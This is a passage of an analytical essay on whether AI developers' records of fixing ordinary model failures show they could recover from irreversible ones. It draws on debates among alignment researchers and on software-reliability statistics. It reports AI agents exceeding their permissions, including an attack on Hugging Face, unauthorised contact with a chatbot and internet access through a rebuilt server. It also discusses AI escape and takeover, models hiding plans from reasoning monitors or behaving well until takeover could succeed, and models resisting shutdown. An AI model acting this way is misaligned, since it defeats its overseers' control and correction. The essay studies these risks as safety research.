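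In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano complains that Yudkowsky often blurs the claim that the critical try has to succeed with the claim that people can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures beforehand. Christiano expects people to learn a lot from trial and error, as in ordinary research and development. Carlsmith also separates the two claims, noting that people landed on the Moon at the first attempt after practising in lower-stakes conditions that were similar enough. The pessimistic case therefore also depends on people being unable to learn enough about AI in safer conditions.

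Both sides' positions depend on whether warning signs come early. Carlsmith says people might catch AIs attempting to take over and learn from those attempts. Sam Marks, another researcher in the debate, has suggested that AI systems may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give people some chances to correct them. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a strategy for early human-level AI that depends on this kind of learning. It prioritizes safeguards that would let a developer change course after building or deploying a misaligned model, and argues that this could work even if nobody solves alignment. Time to detect would matter especially for that strategy, because a developer can't correct a model that it wrongly believes to be safe.

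The attack on Hugging Face may be the closest thing so far to such a warning sign. OpenAI's agents went far beyond what the company had allowed, but OpenAI could still stop them, study the attack and improve its monitoring. Two months later, another of its agents contacted an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI evidently learned something from the first episode, though it's hard to say how much.

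Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, describe a continuum between the time before AI can take over and the time after, rather than a sharp line. Microsoft, for example, would be hard for anyone to shut down, but it couldn't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can observe problems and correct them. They were writing for the AI company Mechanize, which has an interest in the continued development of AI.

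*Irretrievability* partly answers this with the example of the German army, which crossed the border one battalion after another without giving France time to rebuild its defences between the first and the last. People can benefit from gradual change only if they learn and act quickly enough. Barnett and colleagues are right that a middle stage would help, but they don't show how long it would last.

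Much of the discussion under *Irretrievability* concludes that this is a disagreement about degree. One commenter compares it to asking whether a painter will sell enough pictures to cover the rent, which can't be answered by pointing out that selling pictures brings in money. Another says that "first" is a matter of degree, since a spacecraft identical to ten that have flown safely is barely a first try, while the first rocket to leave the atmosphere clearly is one. So people can disagree about how similar today's models are to the dangerous ones, and about how similar they need to be for lessons from one to apply to the other.

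Marks agrees that there will be critical tries, but thinks that research on weaker AIs, and work done by them, can substantially lower the chance of catastrophe. He thinks *Irretrievability* makes clear only that people can prepare for a critical try, not how much that would help.

Another commenter roughly estimates a two-in-three chance of success if people had to pass only one critical try, given the usual human tendency towards optimism. With two such tries, if independent, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − (2/3)², or 56%. After accounting for secrecy, poor understanding of the models and racing between companies, the commenter puts the chance of failure at 80% or 90% if the companies carry on with their current plans.

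These odds are guesses, but they show why it matters how much the lessons from weaker models transfer. If those lessons halved the chance of failing each try, from one in three to one in six, the chance of failing at least one of two tries would drop from 56% to 31%, and the chance of failing at least one of four would drop from 80% to 52%. Two people could agree about every flaw developers have fixed so far and still disagree about whether the lessons would halve the risk on each try or leave it unchanged.

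### Does the pessimistic case predict anything?

Barnett and colleagues make a different objection to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. They say a theory that makes predictions only about future superintelligence can't fail any test available now. Yudkowsky and Soares regard a chatbot's friendliness as weak evidence about its motives, because its developer trained it to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same reasoning would make a coworker's homemade cookies suspicious, since a poisoner would bring cookies too. They argue that such suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of bad motives.

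The book's online appendix lists six kinds of worrying behaviour by present-day AI models, including ChatGPT's sycophancy, and says they look just like what its theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that flattery and the other behaviours are rare and distinctly human. Both sides can therefore use the sycophancy episode as evidence, since it was a tendency that OpenAI didn't intend, but also a familiar human vice that the company noticed and corrected within days.

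The objection is partly right. If a theory fits improving and worsening trends equally well, neither trend can support it, and anyone very confident in it needs other reasons. But that doesn't make the theory false, and its rival has the same problem. If both theories predict the same record until AI becomes able to take over, the record before that point can't show which is right. Barnett and colleagues cite the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-5 as real-world evidence that developers can make AI safer by deploying it and patching the problems. Yudkowsky could accept all of that progress and still expect the critical try to fail. The comparison also overstates what patching achieved, because GPT-1 only continued a piece of text, and part of the change came from training later models to follow instructions.

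Someone who understands a process well enough to predict its end can usually predict something about the middle too. An astronomer who says that an asteroid will hit Earth should be able to say where it will appear next month. Sometimes only the outcome is predictable. For example, a strong chess program will almost certainly beat an amateur, but nobody can say which moves it will play. Since such cases are not the norm, it is reasonable to ask pessimists for at least one prediction about models that can't yet take over.

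Yudkowsky has remarked that many things work under a light load and fail under a heavier one. If this is true of alignment methods, one possible prediction is that fixes that worked in one model will often fail in a much more capable successor.

### What each view implies for failure rates and fix times

These texts are about catastrophe and don't forecast failures per million conversations or median time to fix, so most of the table below is inferred from their arguments. The exception is the claim that models have already become more controllable, which Barnett and colleagues state outright.

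| View | Ordinary failure rate | Time to fix | What would be surprising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky: people learn, but perhaps not enough | Could fall, since developers can patch failures they survive | Could fall while the developer stays in control | Fixes that keep holding as models become far more capable |
| Christiano and Carlsmith: non-fatal failures teach a lot | Should fall as lessons build up | Should fall, especially the time to detect warning signs | Warning signs that developers catch but can't learn from |
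| Barnett and colleagues: repeated patching makes AI safe | Should keep falling | Should fall or stay short | A long rise in failures despite patching |

All three views are compatible with an improving trend. They differ more about recurrence, since the first suggests that more old flaws will return in stronger models. But even a high recurrence rate would not settle the dispute, because Christiano could say that developers learn something from each relapse, and Barnett and colleagues could say that developers will patch the flaw again.

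Fix times also affect how many failures people have to deal with at once. In an example of Carlsmith's, one AI escapes its developer's control and begins to gather power, and later another does the same without any contact between them. If the escapes are six months apart, people may have dealt with the first before the second begins. If they are days apart, people may have to deal with both together. Suppose each escape takes 30 days to detect and contain. With one escape every 180 days, people would be dealing with one about a sixth of the time. With one every five days, they would be dealing with six at any moment. Quick detection and containment could therefore prevent a series of recoverable failures from adding up to an irreversible one. It would do much less against a single AI that could take over before anyone noticed.

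### How far an improving trend should move a belief

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that retries will remain, meaning people could still recover and try again after a very serious AI failure. Suppose also that the chance of an improving trend in ordinary failures is 80% if retries will remain and 70% if they won't. Nobody has measured these probabilities, but they illustrate a trend that is likely in both cases and slightly more likely if retries will remain.

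Imagine 200 possible futures, 100 of each kind. The trend improves in 80 of the futures with retries and 70 of those without, so retries remain in 80 of the 150 futures with an improving trend. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same result:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 / 0.75 = 53%

Years of careful measurement would have raised the belief by about three percentage points. If the trend worsened instead, which here includes any failure to improve, the relevant probabilities would be 0.2 and 0.3:

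(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.10 / 0.25 = 40%

The bad news moves the belief by ten points because people expect it less. Most people on either side already expect developers to get better at fixing ordinary flaws, so they learn little when developers do.

The starting belief matters much more than the trend. An improvement would move somebody who began at 10% to 11%, and somebody who began at 90% to 91%.

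Measurement errors weaken the evidence further. Suppose that analysts detect a real improvement 80% of the time and wrongly report one 20% of the time when there is none. The probability of a reported improvement is then 0.68 if retries will remain (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) and 0.62 if they won't (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). A reported improvement would raise a 50% belief that retries will remain to only 52%.

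### How to defend a larger gap

The small gap between 0.8 and 0.7 rests on the assumption that ordinary failures become rarer mainly because of commercial pressure. Customers complain about bad answers, and companies want to keep their customers, whether or not some later AI could take over the world. Suppose this pressure alone produces an improving trend 70% of the time, with or without retries. In futures with retries, developers also learn something more general about controlling AI, which produces an improving trend in a third of the remaining cases. The probability of an improving trend in those futures is then 0.7 + 0.3 × 1/3, or 0.8. The general learning adds little because the trend was already likely to improve without it.

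Stronger evidence would therefore come from a trend that commercial pressure wouldn't easily produce. One candidate is a fall in the rate of the kinds of failure that no developer had tried to fix. If commercial pressure alone would produce that trend only 20% of the time, and general learning would again produce it in a third of the remaining cases, the probability of seeing the trend would be 0.47 with general learning and 0.2 without it. Seeing the trend would then raise a 50% belief in general learning to 70%. This assumes that general learning is as likely to affect the new measure as the old one, which anyone defending the general learning explanation would have to show.

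One could also argue that fast repairs help keep retries available. If most disasters would grow out of smaller failures that people were too slow to contain, developers in a world without retries would usually have failed to get faster. A person who believed this might put the probability of an improving trend at 0.8 with retries and 0.4 without them. An improvement would then raise a 50% belief in retries to 67%, and a worsening trend would lower it to 25%. The weak point is the assumption about how disasters start. If the critical failure disabled the means of correction, as the 1982 update did to Viking 1, a good record on smaller failures might not help.

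A pessimist could argue that an improving trend is equally likely in futures with and without retries, or even likelier in those without. Yudkowsky says the French generals' experience gave them confident wrong beliefs. The trend might be likelier without retries if success with ordinary flaws similarly persuaded companies to build dangerous AI sooner and with less care. With the probabilities reversed, to 0.7 with retries and 0.8 without, an improvement would lower a 50% belief in retries to 47%.

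Waiting longer doesn't necessarily help either, because the years aren't separate evidence. If commercial pressure explains the first year's improvement, it probably explains the next nine as well, and the tenth year adds almost no evidence. If the years were separate, with the original probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, ten years of improvement would raise the odds by a factor of (8/7)¹⁰, or about 3.8, and a 50% belief would reach 79%.

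## Whether past fixes predict fixes for irreversible failures

An AI failure gets a fix date only if it leaves somebody able to fix it, so the failures developers have already fixed are not a fair sample for predicting whether they will fix a very serious one.

### What a list of fixed failures leaves out

If a failure permanently took away a developer's control of its systems, the developer could never record a fix for it. So a list where every flaw has a fix date would look the same whether unfixable failures were impossible or just hadn't happened yet.

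Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, examined a similar gap in the records of natural disasters. People estimate the risk of giant volcanic eruptions partly from traces of past ones, but an eruption that wiped out humanity's ancestors would have left nobody to find the traces. In one of their examples, such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity would survive it one time in ten. Out of 100 planets like Earth, 50 would have no eruption, 45 would have one that nobody survives, and five would have one that people survive. Only five of the 55 inhabited planets, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. People who took that 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive an eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common eruptions were.

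Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that this gap doesn't bias estimates, and *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, concludes that the simple reading of the historical record is probably sound. One argument for their view is that survival is itself evidence. If a disaster that nobody could survive had a 50% chance of happening, people would still be here half the time, compared with 95% of the time if it had a 5% chance. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by 1.9 to 1, unless people have to take their own survival as given.

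This dispute has limited relevance to AI because it is about how often disasters happen. If Thomas is right, years without an irreversible AI failure are fair evidence that such failures have been rare, but those years still include no example of anyone recovering from one.

Some failures in developers' records caused harm that nobody can reverse, because fixing a flaw doesn't undo its effects. A retrained model may stop giving out a woman's home address, but the man who already has the address still has it. Fix times don't measure whether permanent harm is becoming rarer, but developers could track this by recording what harm remained after each fix.

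The best argument for learning from the existing record is that dangerous failures may first appear in small versions. The attack on Hugging Face may have been one. If such episodes became rarer and easier to stop with each generation of models, that would be much better evidence than faster fixes for models that invent facts. But small versions always stay small for some reason, such as the agents' limited skill, and the evidence becomes weaker if later models no longer have that limit.

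### Correction has to finish before the harm does

To prevent irreversible harm, a developer has to meet this condition:

time to detect + time to contain < time until the harm is irreversible

The permanent fix can come after containment. Cutting the median time to detect and contain a failure from 30 days to 10 helps if the harm takes three weeks to become irreversible, but not if it takes two days.

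If correction times followed a lognormal distribution, with two-thirds of cases within a factor of 3.7 of the median, making corrections three times faster would raise the share finished within two days from about 2% to about 11%. The developer would still be too late about nine times in ten.

The harm may also happen faster. If correction times fell from 30 days to 10 while the time to irreversible harm fell from 60 days to 6, the developer would go from fast enough to too slow even though it had improved. *Irretrievability* describes French commanders who expected the enemy's crossing of the Ardennes to take long enough for them to move their own troops up. Practice at moving those troops wouldn't have shown them that they were wrong about the enemy's speed.

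A practised team could contain a failure much faster than these medians suggest, because it doesn't have to understand the cause before switching something off. When Anthropic suspended two models in June 2026, Willison's script lost access within two minutes. OpenAI's target is to respond to concerning activity within an hour, which would be well before a harm that takes two days is complete.

Detection is harder to speed up. OpenAI's security staff received their alert about the attack on Hugging Face six days after it ended. For irreversible failures, the slowest cases matter more than the median. If a developer usually detects and contains failures within an hour but takes more than a week in one case out of 20, a harm that becomes irreversible after two days will do so in at least one case out of 20. Unannounced drills could measure these delays before a real failure occurs.

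### When a fix disables the means of fixing

The means of correcting a system can also fail, as it did on the Viking 1 lander. It reached Mars in July 1976 for a mission NASA expected to last 90 days, and its operators kept it working for more than six years. Mudgway (1983), in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission*, describes several of the faults they overcame. One of the lander's two command receivers failed. The other lost its signal above 25°C, so the operators limited transmissions to an hour. When the batteries began to lose capacity, engineers recovered some of it by discharging them deeply.

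The lander's record was also improving. Ground stations got good data from the lander in 24 of 29 scheduled sessions in 1981 and in 33 of 34 in 1982, up to October.

After the first receiver was lost, the lander depended on a second that was permanently connected to its main antenna, so commands could arrive only while a stored program kept that antenna pointed at Earth. On 19 November 1982, engineers sent the lander a new battery-charging sequence, which overwrote the antenna's pointing data. The lander didn't transmit when expected, and the team declared an emergency the next day. (*Irretrievability* and NASA's mission page date the loss of the lander to 11 November, but Mudgway's log is more detailed.)

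The team therefore detected the failure in about a day. It first suspected a tripped battery switch, but found the real cause within a week. Engineers then used a simulation to work out where the antenna might be pointing and sent commands through ground transmitters running at about 80 kilowatts. Three early transmissions were useless because the operators had left out a required sequence of bits. In February 1983 the team used new software to send 312 commands in one session. The team received no response from the lander, and the mission ended in March.

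In January 1982, engineers had also programmed the lander to transmit automatically if about eight weeks passed without a command, in case its remaining receiver failed. A February 1983 search for such a transmission found nothing, according to Mudgway's log. This fallback would have used the same antenna, which is probably why it didn't help. JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), an announcement by the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, gives 5 May as the first date for an automatic transmission, so the February search may have been too early. But later attempts to regain contact also failed, according to NASA.

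An AI developer's tools for correcting its models include monitoring software, server controls and the staff accounts that can stop a model. The developer's own changes to these tools can break them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were using a rebuilt server to reach the internet two days after staff brought it online.

A data centre is much easier to reach than Mars, though, and someone can walk in and cut the power. A developer can also test its shutdown and rollback procedures as often as it likes. If 300 realistic drills all succeeded, the 3/*n* rule would put the chance of failure below about 1%. With a second, independent method that was equally reliable, the chance of both failing would be below about 0.01%.

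But independence is hard to achieve. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses experiments in which separate teams wrote different versions of the same program. Using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than if they had failed independently, partly because cases that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others. Similarly, circumstances strange enough to defeat one shutdown method might also defeat the second. Drills also show only that a method works against the models in the drill, not whether it would work against a model that tried to prevent its own shutdown or had already copied itself to other computers.

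### Detection may get harder

OpenAI's plans after the July attack rely heavily on automated monitors that read its models' reasoning and actions. Reasoning, the text a model writes while working towards an answer, can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but monitoring it is useful only if the text reflects what the model goes on to do. Training that penalised a model for writing about forbidden plans could teach it to leave them out of its reasoning. A more capable model might also need to write down fewer of its steps, or be better at recognising when somebody is checking. OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra, that seeing no failures doesn't establish reliability, also applies to these monitors.

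*Irretrievability* gives a reason why an AI could suddenly start behaving badly after a long period of good behaviour. Lending somebody ten dollars doesn't show whether they could be trusted with a billion, because an intelligent thief can tell when stealing is worthwhile. Similarly, an AI that reasoned correctly would conclude that it shouldn't try to overpower people while it couldn't succeed. Tests would miss a tendency that appears only when the AI could succeed.

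Weaker detection could also make a developer's figures look better. Suppose its monitors find 90 of one model's 100 flaws, after five days on average. The next model also has 100 flaws, but the monitors find only the 50 most obvious ones, after three days on average. Measured detection time falls from five days to three, while the number of undetected flaws rises from 10 to 50.

However, better models can also make better monitors, as when Opus 4.7 found the Claude Code bug that Opus 4.6 missed. A developer can also measure whether detection is weakening by training copies of a model to misbehave in known ways, as Kaplan did with small models, and counting how many of them the monitors catch. If the monitors caught 90% in each of several model generations, that would be good evidence that they were keeping up with that kind of failure, but weaker evidence that they would catch a model that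 hid its behaviour in a way the testers hadn't thought of.

### What a clean record can prove

Even if detection works and past failures are representative of future ones, a finite record can't rule out rare exceptions. Suppose developers have fixed all 1,000 flaws they found. By the 3/*n* rule, as many as 0.3% of flaws could still be unfixable, or about 30 of the next 10,000.

That is an upper limit. Littlewood and Strigini also give a formula for the average estimate. If an observer starts with no opinion about the chance of success and sees *n* successes in *n* attempts, the expected chance of success next time is:

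(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If developers have fixed all of the first 1,000 flaws, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance that they can fix the next one at 1,001/1,002, which implies about ten unfixable flaws in the next 10,000. Most of these might be harmless, like a habit of mentioning goblins. But to bring the 95% upper limit on the rate of unfixable flaws down to one in 10,000, developers would have to fix about 30,000 flaws in a row.

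Both calculations assume that future flaws resemble past ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing way to measure how similar two software products are. They ask, for example, whether software that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to software that controls it throughout the flight. It would be at least as hard to say how similar today's models are to one that could disable its developer's controls.

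Their best-known result concerns software that has never failed. Regulators wanted certain catastrophic failures on airliners to happen less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini asked how much failure-free operation it would take to show this. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and who has seen the software run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

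*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

Software that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000, and about a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. For an even chance of another billion hours, the observer would need to have already watched it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs can shorten the wait, but then most of the confidence comes from those beliefs. In one example, an observer can conclude after a 1,000-hour test that the software will probably last a million hours only by more or less believing it from the start.

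Language models accumulate exposure much faster than aircraft do, because hundreds of millions of people use them. A developer could therefore show that some kinds of failure are very rare per conversation. But even billions of these conversations provide no exposure to failures that are possible only in models more capable than any yet deployed.

This limit also applies when developers keep fixing faults. Littlewood and Strigini analysed data from a command-and-control system whose testers were fixing faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.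 If flaws in language models follow this pattern, developers will fix the common ones early and the models' failure rates will fall, but rare flaws will remain, and some of those could be severe.

A fix can also add a fault, as one did on Viking 1. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can reduce a system's reliability. They report that for some large programs, engineers eventually reach a point where the next fix is as likely to make the program worse as better.

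Other fields have accepted these limits. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recognises how hard it is to demonstrate very high reliability by testing. Littlewood and Strigini describe British nuclear industry guidelines under which a safety case could never assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that needed to be safer than that also had to have separate safety systems.

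AI developers could do the same by applying David C's advice on prompt injection to rare failures in general, and using simple, separate controls to limit what a model can reach. This is probably the best answer to rare failures, because nobody has to prove that they won't happen. It works only if the controls are strong enough for the model, and people may want to give the most capable models the most access.

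### What the trend does support

A sustained improvement would still be good evidence about ordinary failures. Suppose a developer fixed 75 of its last 100 flaws within 90 days. If the next flaw is of a similar kind, the chance that the developer will fix it within 90 days is probably between 66% and 83%. A company that builds a product on the model could use that estimate in its planning. If independent tests and severe-failure rates also improved, users could reasonably expect fewer bad answers.

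The trend would also reflect how a developer works. To meet the five conditions in the previous sections, it would have to keep dated records, admit that its models have flaws, check old fixes in new models and let outsiders run tests. Its staff would also have practice at judging reports and withdrawing changes. All of this would help in a much more serious failure, and a developer that couldn't do it when its models flattered users or leaked addresses would be unlikely to manage it in an emergency.

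But ordinary repairs don't test whether a company would quickly make a decision that hurts its business, such as stopping a profitable model, because fixing a bad answer usually pleases customers. The 2026 pauses are better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic gave up time in a competitive race. Fast repairs also don't show that a company will tell outsiders quickly. A faster engineering team wouldn't have shortened OpenAI's 29-day delay in emailing the Australian government about the Medicare portal.
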